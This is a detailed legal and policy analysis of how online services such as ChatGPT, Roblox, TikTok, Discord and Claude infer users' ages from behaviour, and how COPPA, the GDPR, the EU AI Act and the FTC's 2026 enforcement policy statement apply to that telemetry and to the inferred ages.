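Companies tend to add a human review before they close an account. TikTok does not allow users under 13. When its European model flags an account that may belong to a child under 13, a specialist moderator decides whether to ban it, and the user can appeal. TikTok says it uses the prediction only to decide whether to involve a moderator and to monitor and improve the technology. It also says it consulted the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU. A separate system predicts age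 ranges such as 13 to 15, and a moderator can move an account to another age range if its declared birth date does not match the prediction.

The ICO also found human review of accounts flagged as under 13 among the services it contacted. On one service, a reviewer might look at an account within minutes of a report. The evidence can be explicit, such as a post announcing a tenth birthday. Some models also use less direct signs, such as who visits a user's video stream.

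Anthropic requires users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18. It uses classifiers to flag users who say in conversation that they are younger, and it disables an account once a review confirms that it belongs to a minor. This is closer to relying on a user's stated age than to inferring age from behaviour. When Anthropic described the system, in December 2025 according to Gizmodo, it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs in conversation that a user is under 18. In some US states, Anthropic now also blocks people whom Apple's or Google's app store has identified as under 18.

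| System | Signals named | Question | Time to a result | When unsure | Action | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Topics, times of use, usage patterns, account age, stated age | Under 18? | Not stated | Teenage protections | Moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens | None |
| Google, US | Searches, YouTube categories, account age | Under 18? | Not stated | Not stated | Limits advertising, content and apps | None |
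| Google, Europe | Account information | 18 or over? | Not stated | Basic protections stay on | Lifts protections for adults | None |
| Discord | Behaviour, account age, kinds of servers | Teenager or adult? | Not stated | Teenage settings stay on | Opens adult features to adults | "A small percent" in the wrong group |
| Roblox | Friends, play, account use, language, general habits | Which age band? | Updated daily | Stronger action needs more confidence | Can affect access; follow-up age checks | Mean average precision over 0.9; over 80% agreement with reviewers on adults |
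| TikTok, Europe | Profile, videos, other behaviour | Under 13? | Not stated | A moderator decides | Bans the account | None |
| Claude | Age stated in conversation | Under 18? | Not stated | Review | Disables the account | None |

### What the companies disclose about accuracy

Only Roblox publishes detailed measurements, and it made them itself. Its first figure, a mean average precision of over 0.9, describes how well the model ranks users. Average precision for an age band is high if users who belong to the band get higher scores than users who do not. The mean averages these results across bands, and a perfect model would score 1. Roblox's result is good, but one band could still score much lower than the others. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.80 in three bands would give a mean of 0.92, and the 0.80 could be for the youngest children. Roblox does not publish scores for individual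 bands or say where the bands begin and end.

The second figure compares the model with trained human reviewers. When the model is highly confident, its age band matches the reviewers' label for adults more than 80% of the time. The two may therefore disagree in nearly one case in five, and the reviewers may be wrong too. Roblox also reports that over 99% of its high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad band from day to day. This makes the system more predictable but doesn't show that its estimates are correct.

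For ChatGPT, the only available error rate comes from the press. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that its age inference model classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Keegan does not say who measured the rate, on which users or at what threshold, and OpenAI may have improved the model since. The rate at which the model classifies adults as minors is unknown. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were given teenage restrictions, but complaints cannot show how common the problem is.

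Other published numbers do not measure accuracy. Discord told users in September 2026 that more than 90% of them would not be asked to confirm their age. Many of those people never try to enter an adults-only space, so Discord would have no reason to ask them, however accurate its model was. Its help page says only that "a small percent of accounts" will be put in the wrong group. TikTok removes around 6 million underage accounts a month worldwide, using all its methods combined. Nobody can calculate recall or precision from that number without knowing how many children remain or how many removals were mistakes. The year-long European pilot of the new model added only thousands of removals.

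When the ICO asked the four services directly, they said they use precision and recall, regular testing, human review and "ground truth" data, some of it from credit reference agencies. They did not give their thresholds, explain how they chose them, or provide any error rates. Credit records are a poor source of labels for this purpose because they can help confirm that someone is an adult but contain little about children.

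### Under 18 or under 13

Most deployed age inference systems are designed to separate minors from adults, so an under-18 flag is weak evidence that a user is under 13, COPPA's age limit.

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 3% are under 13, 15% are aged 13 to 17, and the rest are adults. A model flags 88% of the minors, in line with the figure reported for ChatGPT, and 5% of the adults. It flags 26,400 children under 13, 132,000 teenagers and 41,000 adults, so only about 13% of the flagged users are under 13. If the model caught every child under 13, that share would rise to about 15%.

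ChatGPT's model would probably flag the nine-year-old who registered as 18. OpenAI would then move her into a product designed for teenagers, and its documents describe no further prediction that would distinguish her from a 17-year-old. Google would turn off personalised advertising for her, as it would for any other minor. TikTok's European model does predict whether a user is under 13, and Roblox's age bands may also identify under-13s, since the results of its face and document checks include a category for them.

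The ICO found very limited information on how well profiling performs at age 13, and it does not accept profiling as a replacement for a robust check at sign-up. It also cites Ofcom research in which most children aged 8 to 12 said that services had not asked them to prove their age. This included the two services that the ICO knows use profiling to find under-13s. The ICO reads this as a sign that profiling has limited effectiveness. The finding is suggestive, but a moderator can remove a child's account without asking for proof of age, so the survey does not measure how many children the models miss.

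TikTok bans users its moderators judge to be under 13. COPPA's usual route is to seek a parent's consent, but none of these companies describes contacting a parent in response to a low age estimate, even a correct one.

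## Whether interaction data and an inferred age are protected data

The game company holds two weeks of touches, messages and session times from the player who registered as 18. It also holds its age model's estimate, based on that data, that she is probably nine. COPPA may protect one of these but not the other, whereas the GDPR protects both in almost every case where the company could act on them.

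### What COPPA protects in the telemetry

COPPA applies to personal information, which means individually identifiable information that an operator collects online about a person. The amended rule (FTC, 2025) lists eleven kinds, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. An age model can work without those three, so device identifiers, voice recordings and a broad final clause are more relevant to it.

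A persistent identifier is personal information by itself if it can be used to recognise a user over time and across different websites or services. An IP address, a device's serial number and a customer number in a cookie all qualify. Before 2013, such identifiers counted only when combined with other identifying details. When the FTC (2024) proposed the latest amendments, several commenters objected that these identifiers identify a device, not a person, but the agency kept the broader definition. An account number that works only inside one game might not meet the "across different websites" requirement, but this rarely helps the operator, because an online game can hardly avoid receiving an IP address.

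A recording of a child's voice is also personal information by itself. Transcripts, touches, session times and most typed messages count only if another item on the list covers them.

The last item on the list, often called the catch-all clause, usually covers interaction data. It applies to information about the child or her parents that the operator collected online from the child and combined with another identifier on the list. (The clause is paragraph 11 in the amended rule, but the FTC's commentary uses its old number, 10.) In 1999 the FTC gave a child's hobbies or toys as examples. Swipe speed or a liking for dinosaurs doesn't identify a child by itself, but either becomes personal information once the operator stores it with a device number. This is true even if the player never chose to submit her swipes, because the rule's definition of collection includes passive tracking.

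The clause applies only if the operator actually combines the two. A coalition of state attorneys general asked the FTC to include information that someone could reasonably link to a child's personal information, but the agency declined. The clause therefore doesn't cover a log of swipes with no name, account or device code attached, even if an analyst could work out who made them.

COPPA may not cover touch data that never leaves a tablet or toy. The Entertainment Software Association, a games trade group, made this argument to the FTC about photographs, saying that an operator doesn't collect them online if its app processes them only on the device.

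### Voice, gait and typing rhythm

The 2025 amendments added to the list biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise an individual automatically or semi-automatically. The examples include fingerprints, voiceprints, gait patterns and facial templates. Two of the FTC's drafting decisions affect age inference.

The agency had proposed to include "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". An age estimate from a child's voice would easily have fitted that description, but so would much other data, and industry groups objected. One feared that the phrase would cover the skill assessments and usage times that a reading app derives from a child's speech. Another asked about a child's movements in a virtual reality game and the transcript of a conversation with a connected toy.

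The FTC dropped the phrase because it might include data that cannot currently be used to identify and contact anyone. It said it had meant only templates, such as the set of numbers a face recognition system computes from a photograph, and it added several kinds of template to the examples. An age estimated from a voice, such as "about nine years old", describes millions of children, so it is not a template and therefore not a biometric identifier. The recording used to make the estimate is still personal information.

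A learning-engineering consortium also asked the FTC to name typing patterns and mouse movements among the examples, and two other groups asked for keystroke dynamics or typing cadence. The agency added none of them and gave no specific reason.

A record of someone's typing or swiping meets the general definition, even though it isn't on the list, if it can identify that person. The listed examples follow the words "such as", and the FTC rejected a closed list because recognition technology changes quickly. Its commentary cites a study that picked out virtual reality users from a pool of more than 50,000, with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of head and hand motion.

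The definition covers biometric data that "can be used" to recognise a person, even if the operator does not use it that way. Industry groups wanted to limit it to data that an operator actually uses for recognition. The FTC refused, partly because operators could then collect sensitive data and keep it for later. The game company's typing-rhythm data can therefore fall within the definition even if the company promises to use it only to infer age. Whether the records are detailed enough to recognise a person is a factual question, but it is plausible that they are, since researchers who test age models already have to guard against such recognition.

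### Does COPPA cover the inferred age?

The main text on this point is one sentence in the FTC's 2025 commentary. The FTC reasons that COPPA regulates the collection of personal information from a child, so inferred data "derived from information collected from sources other than a child" cannot be personal information.

*Little Data, Big Requirements* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm InfoLawGroup, quotes this sentence under the heading "Inferred Data Not Regulated by COPPA", which is broader than the sentence itself. If a data broker guesses from a mother's purchases that she has a nine-year-old and sells the guess to the game company, that inference is outside COPPA. The sentence does not address inferences like the company's own estimate, which comes from the player's touches and messages.

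The 2024 proposal addressed inferred data at least partly. The FTC had asked whether it should add data "inferred about, but not directly collected from, children" to the definition, and decided not to. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Modifications to Strengthen COPPA Regulations* reports that decision correctly. But the FTC also wrote that the definition's existing catch-all clause could cover some inferred data if an operator combined it with data that already met the definition.

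The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that this approach "mischaracterizes" the clause, and other trade groups asked the FTC to confirm that the clause does not cover inferences. Consumer Reports asked the FTC to state that an inference about a child is information "concerning the child", so that parents could learn of it and delete it. Some companies proposed an exemption for information that an operator combines with a persistent identifier solely to support its internal operations. The FTC accepted none of these suggestions, left the clause unchanged, and did not repeat its 2024 explanation.

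The argument against coverage is that the company produced the age estimate itself, whereas the clause is about information that the operator "collects online from the child". The player supplied only touches and messages.

This argument would also leave a player's average bedtime unprotected, since that is a new number the company computes from her session times. It would be strange if covered data lost its protection by being averaged. An age model differs from an average because it also relies on what it learned from other people's data, but it is not obvious that this difference should matter to a parent. The FTC also describes the clause as giving broad coverage. An age that an operator infers from a child's own telemetry and stores with her device number is more likely than not covered by COPPA, but the rule does not settle the point.

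Many models, including Roblox's, also use information about a player's friends. The catch-all clause requires information to come from the child herself, but an estimate based on her classmates' ages comes from other children. The FTC has not said how much of an estimate must come from the child when it mixes her own touches with friends' ages and a school record. The FTC has said that an operator does not collect personal information when it learns a visitor's age from a source other than the child, such as a reliable third-party platform.

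Keeping the telemetry on the device could strengthen the case for treating the inferred age as protected data. If a model inside a toy analyses the child's speech and sends only "under 13" to the company's server, the company receives the inferred age online from the child's toy. Computing the age on the server would look less like collecting it from the child.

Whether an inferred age is itself personal information matters less than one might expect. COPPA requires consent for using personal information as well as collecting it, so running the model on covered telemetry is a regulated use unless an exception applies. If the company sends an advertiser the estimate "probably nine" with the player's device number, it discloses personal information regardless of the estimate's status, because the device number is personal information.

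Whether an age estimate is personal information matters most once the data behind it is gone. Suppose a company deletes a child's touch data after a month but keeps the age estimate on her account. Her parents' right to have the estimate deleted, and the ban on keeping children's personal information indefinitely, apply only if the estimate is itself personal information.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 enforcement policy statement also leaves this open. It recognises that age inference can involve collecting personal information from a child, and it requires operators who want its protection to promptly delete what they collected to determine age. It does not specify whether they must also delete the resulting age. An operator presumably has to keep some record of the result to act on it. In 2025 the FTC rejected the idea that a record of a user being 12, or 40, would in itself violate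 the rule.

### Why an inferred age is personal data under the GDPR

Most of these difficulties don't arise under the GDPR, because information about an identifiable player is personal data whether a company collected it from her, bought it or computed it. The player's touches qualify because the company stores them under her account, so the GDPR needs no separate rule about combining them with an identifier.

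The regulation also expressly covers predictions. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, for instance to predict their health, interests or behaviour. The definition doesn't list age as an example, but Shaffique and van der Hof (2025) conclude in *Behavioural profiling for age assurance* that it is broad enough to include age.

*Nowak* (2017) is the leading judgment on assessments of people. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. The court reasoned that "any information" includes opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

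An inferred age relates to the player through its content, because it describes her, through its purpose, because the company computes it to decide how to treat her, and through its effect, because it can change what she is allowed to do. The assessor in *Nowak* was a human examiner, but the court's reasoning does not depend on that.

An estimate can be personal data even if it is wrong. If the player is a 31-year-old who likes simple games, "probably nine" is inaccurate personal data about her. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Neither provision would make sense if the law did not cover false information.

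An earlier judgment, *YS and Others* (2014), comes closest to a counterargument. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files, and the court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. This doesn't help the game company much, because "probably nine" is a statement about a person rather than an application of legal rules to facts about them.

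### When telemetry is no longer personal data

Whether information is personal data can depend on who holds it. The main recent authority is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

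The court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for every holder. The data may not be personal for a recipient that has no means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the people concerned. They remained personal data for the Board, which could match codes to names, and the Board had to tell people about the recipient when it collected their comments. The case was about the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

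Suppose the game company sends coded swipes to an outside developer of age models. The swipes are personal data for the company, because it can match each code to an account. They may not be personal data for the developer, but removing account numbers is often not enough to ensure that. A full keystroke log contains the typed messages, as Brekke and Bours noted about their own method, and a nine-year-old's messages may well include her name and school. Detailed motion data can also be used to recognise a person, as the virtual reality study found.

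If a company deletes every account and device identifier and keeps only swipes that nobody can match to a player, the remaining data is probably anonymous and outside the GDPR. But the company can't use that data to decide how to treat a particular player. To turn off a player's personalised advertising, for example, it has to connect the age estimate to their account or device, and this link makes the data personal.

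In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the court's approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, by adding three sentences to Article 4 (Millendorf, *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*). Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if someone else can.

The EU's data protection authorities oppose the proposed new definition, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. A draft from the member states' Council removed it in February 2026, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports. It was still missing from the compromise text of 21 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *European Digital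 Compliance* (2026) reports that the wider proposal was still going through the legislative procedure in August.

Dropping the amendment would leave the judgment in force. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), which compiles governments' comments, France welcomes keeping the current definition as the court interprets it in its latest case law.

### When behaviour reveals something more sensitive

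Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of sensitive data unless a specific exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation and, in some circumstances, biometric data. The list does not include age or being a child. An estimate that a player is nine therefore does not by itself need an Article 9 exception, but it needs a lawful basis like any other personal data.

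The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when a company processes them to identify a person uniquely. Using a player's typing rhythm to estimate her age band doesn't do that. Comparing today's typing with her stored profile, to check whether she has handed the phone to her brother, probably does. COPPA is stricter on this point because it covers biometric data that could be used to recognise her, even if the company doesn't use them that way.

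Health is the harder category because many of the signals that suggest a young child, such as missed targets, slow typing or unusual spelling, can also result from a motor impairment or a learning disability. The Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly, most clearly in *OT* (C-184/20). Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Names are not on the Article 9 list, but the court held in 2022 that publishing these names counted as processing special-category data because readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from them.

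Later judgments went further. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make almost every touchscreen log health data, since some analyst could deduce something about motor control from it. That seems too broad. A partner's name supports a fairly direct deduction, while a clumsy swipe can come from a small child, a cracked screen or someone who is eating. The argument for health data is much stronger if the telemetry shows that a user operates her tablet with a switch, or if the company records that she needs speech software because of a disability.

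Suppose a model takes the 15-year-old for an eight-year-old because of her motor impairment, and its estimate stays the same after she verifies her age with a document. The service now stores two ages that reveal little separately but together suggest that her movements are unlike those of most people her age. The *ChildCI* follow-up study developed similar measurements for a health purpose, early cognitive and motor screening. A service could reduce this risk by deleting the behavioural estimate, and no longer computing it, once it has a verified age.

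Messages can reveal sensitive facts more directly. A child who tells a chatbot about her asthma or her first communion discloses information about her health or religion, and a model that analyses the conversation to estimate her age also processes that information.

COPPA has no equivalent of Article 9 of the GDPR. Some commenters asked the FTC to add health data and student behavioural data to the definition of personal information. The FTC declined and pointed out that other federal privacy rules protect at least some data of both kinds.

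### Age groups under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own definition of biometric data. Shaffique and van der Hof point out that it includes data about behavioural characteristics and, unlike the GDPR's definition, does not require that the data can identify anyone. A typing rhythm that cannot identify anyone can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

| Law | Which biometric data it covers | Typing rhythm that a company uses only to infer age |
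|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Identifiers that can be used to recognise an individual | Covered if it could recognise her |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Data that a company processes to identify someone uniquely | Not covered as biometric data |
| EU AI Act | Data from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics | Covered, on Shaffique and van der Hof's reading |

The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as an AI system that sorts people into categories on the basis of biometric data, and one of the Act's recitals names age as a possible category. The definition excludes systems that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Age inference would rarely fall under this exclusion, since a game can run without it.

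Shaffique and van der Hof consider it almost certain that behavioural profiling to infer age counts as biometric categorisation. This is convincing for a model that uses touches, typing rhythm or voice, but less so for one that relies on account age, friends and topics of conversation, because these describe what someone does on a service more than how they move, type or speak.

Biometric categorisation is high-risk under the Act only if it sorts people by sensitive or protected attributes. A recital ties these attributes to the GDPR's special categories, which do not include age, although "protected" could be read to cover age because it is a protected ground in EU anti-discrimination law. Shaffique and van der Hof mention a model that infers a user's political or philosophical beliefs to estimate her age, which might make the system high-risk, but they think this unlikely in practice. The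 high-risk rules for such systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that use a biometric categorisation system in the EU to inform the people exposed to it, even if the system is not high-risk. If the game company infers age from how European players swipe and type, it probably has to tell all of them, including the adults.

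## Collecting behaviour before parental consent under COPPA

COPPA requires an operator to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child, but an age model can recognise a child only after the operator has collected data about her behaviour. By the time the game company's model estimated that the player was probably nine, the company had already stored two weeks of her touches, messages and session times under her account. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this a "chicken-versus-egg" dilemma.

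Face scans and document checks also involve collecting data before parental consent, but the problem is worse for behaviour because estimating an age from it takes longer. A service can take a photograph, estimate an age and delete the photograph within a minute. Among services in the ICO's review that used behaviour to tailor what users see, the quickest model needed 4.2 days.

### How the circle affects each kind of service

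The operator of a service aimed primarily at children must treat every user as a child from the start, so it doesn't need to collect behaviour to find out whether parental consent is required. Its notice to the parent must list what it intends to collect and how it will use it. A learning app for preschoolers could therefore state in the notice that it will record the child's touches on the screen and use them in a model that estimates age. It could also ask the parent how old the child is.

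A general-audience operator can usually record a child's behaviour without violating COPPA if it doesn't know the user is a child. COPPA doesn't apply to the operator until it has actual knowledge that it is collecting or maintaining a particular child's information, and the FTC's position is that such operators have no duty to investigate their visitors' ages. If the game is for a general audience, the two weeks of recording were probably lawful under COPPA. But because COPPA also covers maintaining information, once the company learns that a player is a child, it can't keep the old telemetry just because it didn't know when it collected it. Cooley warns that an operator in this position may have to get a parent's consent or delete everything it holds about the child.

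Suppose a model estimates that a user is probably nine, and the company wants a face scan to confirm this. The company would then be asking for a photograph of someone it already suspects is a child, without a parent's knowledge.

The conflict between inferring age from behaviour and limiting data collection is greatest for mixed-audience services. Under the COPPA rule's definition of these services, operators may identify children by "another means" than asking their age, but until they have done so they may collect personal information only for the limited purposes in section 312.5(c). They may therefore sort visitors with a behavioural model, but generally may not collect the data the model needs.

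The FTC's 2025 commentary makes it hard to argue that the definition lets an operator collect data while the model is running. That argument relies on the definition banning only collection "prior to" using another means. An industry commenter had asked for permission to collect photographs to estimate a visitor's age as "another means". The FTC replied that it had not proposed such an exception and had not intended the phrase to create one.

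The operator could instead get the child's age from a reliable third-party platform, since the FTC does not treat information from such a platform as collected from the child. Or the model could run on the child's device during the first few minutes of play and send the operator only an age band. This second option depends on the argument that touch data is not collected online if it never leaves the device. It would suit a short opening game, but not a model that needs two weeks of play and a list of friends.

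The most practical route is to ask for a birth date first. Under the rule, a mixed-audience service counts as child-directed only for visitors it has identified as under 13. If a player indicates on a neutral form that she is 18, the company may record her play, and a model can later check her answer. If she indicates that she is nine, the company needs a parent's consent from that moment or must stay within the exceptions.

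### The exceptions in section 312.5(c)

The COPPA Rule lists nine situations in which an operator may collect some personal information without prior parental consent, but most are too narrow to cover collecting behavioural data for a model that infers age.

| Exception | What the operator may collect | Use for age inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asking for consent | A name or online contact information | None |
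| 2. Voluntarily telling a parent about a child's activity | The parent's online contact information | None |
| 3–4. Answering a child's request, once or repeatedly | Online contact information | None, because other uses are forbidden |
| 5–6. Child safety, site security, liability and legal process | Names and online contact information | Does not extend to touches or messages |
| 7. Internal operations | A persistent identifier and no other personal information | Arguable |
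| 8. Services embedded in someone else's child-directed site | A persistent identifier of a user who registered earlier as a non-child | None, because the operator already has an age |
| 9. Voice requests | An audio file with the child's voice and no other personal information | None, because other uses are forbidden |

Under the voice exception, a talking toy may record a child's question, answer it and delete the recording immediately. The toy may not also estimate her age from the recording before deleting it, because the exception allows only one use.

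### Whether telemetry can count as internal operations

The internal-operations exception lets an operator collect a persistent identifier, such as a device number, only for certain activities necessary to run the service. These include authenticating users, personalising content, protecting the security or integrity of the user or the service, and ensuring legal compliance. The operator may not use the information to contact someone, build a profile of them or do anything else unless one of these activities requires it.

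The game company could argue that finding out which users are children counts as legal compliance, since COPPA requires it to treat them differently. It could also argue that this counts as personalisation. The FTC declined a request from a coalition of state attorneys general to limit that term to settings that users choose for themselves and exclude personalisation based on what they search for, buy and watch. One commenter had defended profile-based personalisation as a way to deliver age-appropriate content and restrict contact by adults, which are among the main purposes of age inference.

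The condition that causes most trouble is "no other personal information". Touches that a company stores with a device number are personal information under the rule's catch-all clause, so a strict reading would rule out all telemetry. It would also rule out most personalisation, because a service can't recommend the next game without recording which games the device has already played. Some activity data must therefore be allowed alongside the identifier, but the rule doesn't specify how much, and the FTC left it unchanged when trade groups asked for an express exemption. An email address, a message in which a child gives her name, or a typing record detailed enough to recognise her would probably take the company outside the exception.

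The ban on profiles is a further obstacle, since a daily age score based on someone's habits looks a lot like a profile. The company could reply that the ban has an exception for the listed activities, which the FTC made clearer in 2025. But the FTC also stressed that the exception covers only what is "necessary" for those activities. A company that could ask for a birth date may struggle to show that it needs to analyse how its visitors swipe, although its case is stronger if it can show that many of the birth dates it gets are false.

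The FTC has sometimes read the list of activities broadly. In 2013 it said the list already covered spam protection, payment functions and debugging, though the rule names none of them. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that an operator could "take its chances" on that reading, and he treated the uncertainty as a defect in the rule.

The exception plausibly covers a modest model, such as one that uses tap counts and session times stored under a device number only to decide who needs a parent's consent. It is unlikely to cover a model like Roblox's, which also analyses language and friends. A company that relies on the exception must name the specific internal operations in its online notice and explain how it prevents profiling. It can also ask the FTC to add age inference to the list of permitted activities. The FTC must then invite public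 comment and decide within 120 days.

### The exception that the FTC refused in 2025

While revising the rule, the FTC asked whether it should exempt biometric data that operators promptly delete. Some industry groups supported the idea because it would help with identity and age checks. The state attorneys general objected that even data held temporarily is exposed to attack and misuse, and another opponent pointed out that it is hard to verify that a company has deleted data.

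The FTC accepted that biometric data is useful for age assurance but refused the exemption "at this time". It reasoned that the data is uniquely personal and can't be changed, so the benefits of protecting it outweigh the burden of getting a parent's consent. This reasoning is much stronger for faces and fingerprints than for login times, but the FTC did not create a separate exception for less sensitive age-check data.

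Rijo notes that all five commissioners voted for the amended rule, but Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote that the agency had "missed the opportunity" to let operators collect children's information solely to verify age, as long as they promptly deleted it. His examples were photographs and government identity documents.

In the same statement, Ferguson criticised his colleagues for addressing a different flaw in the rule with "unenforceable predictions" about what the FTC would treat as a violation, instead of changing the rule. Thirteen months later, when he was chairman, the FTC addressed age checks by announcing when it would not enforce the rule.

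### The workshop and the enforcement statement

The announcement followed an online workshop on 28 January 2026. *FTC Throws Its Weight Behind Age-Verification at Public Workshop* (Larkin, 2026) reports that Google and Meta described age inference as their default, often requiring identity documents only when a user disputes the result. *Key Takeaways from FTC Age Verification Workshop* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says panellists also wanted regulators to clarify how companies may process children's data during an age check, particularly when a child lies about her age and the system detects it later, as with the player who registered as 18.

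In *Closing Remarks for Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Age Verification Technologies*, Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, acknowledged that some age verification methods need personal information before an operator can notify a parent or get consent. He said that COPPA should not impede such technology, and asked researchers for evidence on accuracy, privacy and how easily children get round the checks.

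The Federal Trade Commission issued its enforcement policy statement on 25 February 2026. It will not bring a COPPA case against a mixed-audience or general-audience operator for collecting, using or disclosing personal information to determine a user's age without prior parental consent. This covers age inference as well as face scans and document checks. An operator has to meet six conditions:

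- It uses and discloses the information only to determine age.
- It shares the information only with third parties that it has taken reasonable steps to check can protect it, and gets their written assurances on security, use and deletion.
- It keeps the information no longer than it needs to determine age, and then promptly deletes it.
- Its privacy policy clearly tells parents and children what it collects for this purpose.
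- It uses reasonable security safeguards.
- It takes reasonable steps to determine that its method is likely to give "reasonably accurate results as to the user's age".

The operator must also comply with the COPPA Rule "in every other respect" when it handles children's personal information. The statement excludes services aimed primarily at children. It also warns general-audience operators that an age check can give them actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

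The statement is most useful to the general-audience game company after the model's first estimate. The company could then ask the player for a face scan without first getting her parent's consent, if it met the conditions.

### How behavioural inference fits the conditions

The conditions suit a check that collects data only to determine age and then ends. Most behavioural inference reuses data collected for other purposes. The game company recorded touches to run the game and session times to recommend what to play next, then later ran both through its age model.

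The statement appears to protect that later use, but not the original collection, which had another purpose. This hardly matters for a general-audience game, because COPPA probably allowed the collection anyway. But if a mixed-audience game started recording before it asked for an age, and no exception covered that recording, the company broke the rule. It would then lose the statement's protection for the age model as well, because that protection depends on complying with the rule in every other respect.

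Declaring from the outset that the telemetry serves both purposes doesn't help. If the company collects touches to determine age, the first condition forbids using them for anything else, and a game can't run without responding to touches. The company could record a separate copy solely for the age model, but then it would be storing more data about children to satisfy a privacy rule. At Roblox, the recommendations team helps build the summary of habits that the age model uses, so separating the two purposes could mean redesigning the system.

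The first condition clearly rules out some uses. Larkin reports that a workshop participant from SuperAwesome, a marketing company that focuses on young people, said accurate age checks could allow more precise advertising. A company that used its age-check data to target ads would lose the statement's protection.

Prompt deletion is difficult because a model that recalculates ages every day has no obvious end point, whereas a face scan has served its purpose once it produces an age. If the purpose is to keep checking for as long as the account exists, the company could claim to need the data for just as long, which would make the condition almost meaningless. A company could instead delete each day's touch data after two weeks. It is uncertain whether the FTC would consider that prompt, but it is at least a fixed limit. OpenAI stops its predictions once an adult has verified her age, which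 also fits the condition better than endless monitoring.

Deleting data early makes some models less useful. For example, a model cannot detect that a teenager has given her account to a younger brother without some record of how she used to play. Cooley points out that the statement offers no new protection for keeping age-check information to prevent later attempts to get around the check. Cooley also reads the statement as not covering the use of children's data to train age models.

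The accuracy condition doesn't specify a minimum accuracy rate. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for the FTC to Revise Its COPPA Age Verification Enforcement Policy* (2026), a letter from three advocacy groups, contrasts it with a Utah social media law that requires at least 95% accuracy. New York's proposed rules would set minimum accuracy levels, require systems to detect 98% of attempts to circumvent them, and require annual certification by a third party.

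A numerical accuracy threshold would help only if regulators also defined what it measures. If only 3% of users are under 13, a model that never flags anyone would be 97% accurate overall and would pass a 95% threshold. A useful standard would set a minimum recall for children just under 13 and a maximum rate of false flags.

The letter also asks for tests of whether accuracy differs between demographic groups. Its example is a face model that systematically overestimates Black children's ages and so denies them COPPA's protection. A behavioural model could likewise overestimate the age of a child who has typed since she was six. The FTC's condition would let a company report good average accuracy without checking for either problem.

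### Support and criticism

Companies that sell age checks welcomed the statement. White, in *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, quotes Julie Dawson of Yoti, one of the largest of these companies, as writing that 2026 might be the year in which the "'actual knowledge' paradox begins to unwind". The paradox is that online services have an incentive to avoid learning that a user is a child. The statement makes checking a user's age less risky, but it doesn't change a service's duties once it learns that the user is a child.

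Laura Riposo VanDruff, a former FTC privacy official, told White that this puts companies "in a bind". If they check ages, they follow the FTC's policy but increase their legal exposure wherever the rest of their COPPA compliance falls short. Learning that a user is a minor can also trigger a "cascade" of state requirements, such as stricter default settings and limits on profiling. The COPPA risk is more than theoretical. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that the agency was "willing and eager" to enforce the amended rule.

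The main objection to the statement is that it reverses the order COPPA depends on, which is consent before collection. The Center for Digital Democracy calls the result a "collect-first, protect-later model" and describes the category of age inference as "essentially unbounded", because almost any behaviour can be an input. The Center is right that none of the six conditions limits how much an operator collects at the start. They restrict only what it does with the data afterwards, so a company could record every touch, search and friendship and call all of it age data.

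The letter's complaint about security is weaker. The letter says the statement requires less than the 2025 rule, which requires operators to have a written security programme and a published retention policy for children's data. But the statement protects an operator only if it follows the rest of the rule, so an operator that dropped those safeguards for age data would probably lose that protection.

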